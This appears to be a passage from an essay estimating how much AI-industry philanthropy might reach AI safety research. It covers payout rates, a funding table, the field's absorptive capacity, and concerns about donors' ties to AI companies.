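The 10% rate is the weakest part of the estimate. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich says that even after earlier waves of new wealth, the rich have tended to give about 1% to 1.5% a year. That figure isn't quite comparable, because he seems to mean a share of their whole wealth, while Ransohoff's 10% is a share of money already meant for charity. American law requires private foundations to pay out only 5% a year. It sets no minimum for donor-advised funds, which are accounts in which people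 set money aside for charity and take the tax deduction immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, so on average they pay out faster than critics suggest, though some pay out nothing for decades.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Reich in that conversation that he thinks $400 billion and 10% are both reasonable guesses, because these donors may be in a hurry, but he stressed how uncertain the figures are. In Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), a consultant is more skeptical, having heard similar excitement about the Giving Pledge and other supposed windfalls over the past 15 years.

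All the money also depends on the price of two companies' shares. If those prices fell because AI turned out to be less powerful than investors hoped, AI safety would need less money anyway, but if they fell because of a terrible accident, the money would disappear just when people needed it most. Something similar happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave large grants and then closed when the exchange collapsed. By then, some people had already left their jobs to start new organizations.

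### How much would reach AI safety?

Most of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and curing diseases. The table shows how much of the $512 billion AI safety would get each year, depending on the rate of giving and the share that goes to AI safety.

| Paid out each year | Total donations | 5% goes to AI safety | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $7.7 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
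| 5% | $25.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $5.1 billion | $12.8 billion |
| 10% | $51.2 billion | $2.6 billion | $10.2 billion | $25.6 billion |

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario that falls in the middle of the table. It starts from a slightly smaller pool than Ransohoff's and subtracts money that stays invested or goes elsewhere. In the main case, funding for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays about level until 2035. PierreChuzeville offers this as a scenario for debate, not a forecast. The jump occurs because the scenario assumes that both companies' shares become easy to sell in the same year. Anthropic's early listing makes a more gradual rise more likely.

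Whether $6.84 billion would be enough depends on which estimate of the optimum one accepts. It's nearly seven times the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley wanted governments to spend. But 1% of American GDP is about $310 billion, or 45 times the $6.84 billion. Even the highest figure in the table is only a twelfth of that $310 billion. If donors gave away the whole $512 billion, it would cover spending at 1% of GDP for about 20 months.

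The comparison is a little unfair to donors, because Jones's 1% covers more than research, and companies' own spending should count toward it too. Still, anyone who accepts Jones's published numbers can't expect philanthropy to close the gap. If the right budget is instead a few billion dollars, the gap might close within two or three years.

### Too much money for this year, or enough?

A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can spend in a year before the quality of what it buys falls sharply. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, AI safety's capacity is only $0.92 billion in 2028, about an eighth of the money available. Capacity catches up in 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go toward training people and building organizations.

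These capacity figures look low. The scenario starts from $220 million of funding in 2025. Funders with published figures are giving very roughly $600 million in 2026, though on a looser definition of safety. There is also some evidence that spending can grow quickly without becoming less effective. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works there, thinks the impact per dollar stayed about the same.

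The team had three people investigating grants in late 2025, or one for every $47 million. At that rate, the world would need about 150 grant investigators to give away $6.84 billion. Hazell estimated that there were between 30 and 60, so this shortage could be fixed. The shortage of researchers is larger. If each one costs $400,000 a year, $6.84 billion would employ about 17,000, more than 15 times the number McAleese counted in the whole field. Some of the money could instead buy computing for automated researchers, but those still do badly on problems that nobody knows how to score.

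A field that can't use more money now may still be too small. A hospital whose surgeons are all busy can't do more operations this month however much money it gets, but if it has a long waiting list, it should hire and train more surgeons. In the same way, AI safety effort could be at its optimum for this year and far below the level that would be best in 2030.

Suppose that with today's staff, another $1 billion of safety research would avoid only $500 million of expected harm. Spending it now would be a waste. But if $100 million of training meant that the same $1 billion, spent three years later, would avoid $3 billion of harm, the training would be an excellent investment. The field would have enough safety research only if more of it wasn't worth the cost even with good people available, and we can't determine whether that's true from low absorptive capacity.

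Waiting for capacity to grow risks spending the money too late. If dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, as in the earlier example, money held from 2028 to 2033 has only a one-in-three chance of being spent in time.

Expected future donations are also a poor reason to give less today. A donor who adds $10 million to a $7 billion budget in 2028 will probably fund something that only just missed being funded. The same $10 million in 2026 could train the people who will decide how to spend that budget, or start an organization that will be ready to use it. Expected donations therefore strengthen the case for spending on capacity now and weaken the case for saving money to spend on ordinary research later.

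Much of the new money will come from people who made their fortunes at the companies they hope to make safer. They may prefer to fund the technical research they know, which is also the work those companies are most likely to pay for themselves. TNW raises the worry that independent scrutiny of AI developers will depend on the developers' share prices. Donors with no shares in AI companies could do more good per dollar by funding investigations, or advocacy for rules, that the industry's donors find uncomfortable.

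Donations mostly buy research. A foundation can pay for a better way to monitor agents, but it can't make a reckless developer use it or make two rivals pause together. Reich criticizes Ransohoff's essay for leaving out government, which has far more money than even these donors and can pass laws. If the shortage is of safeguards at the least careful companies, the $512 billion in charitable accounts won't fix it.
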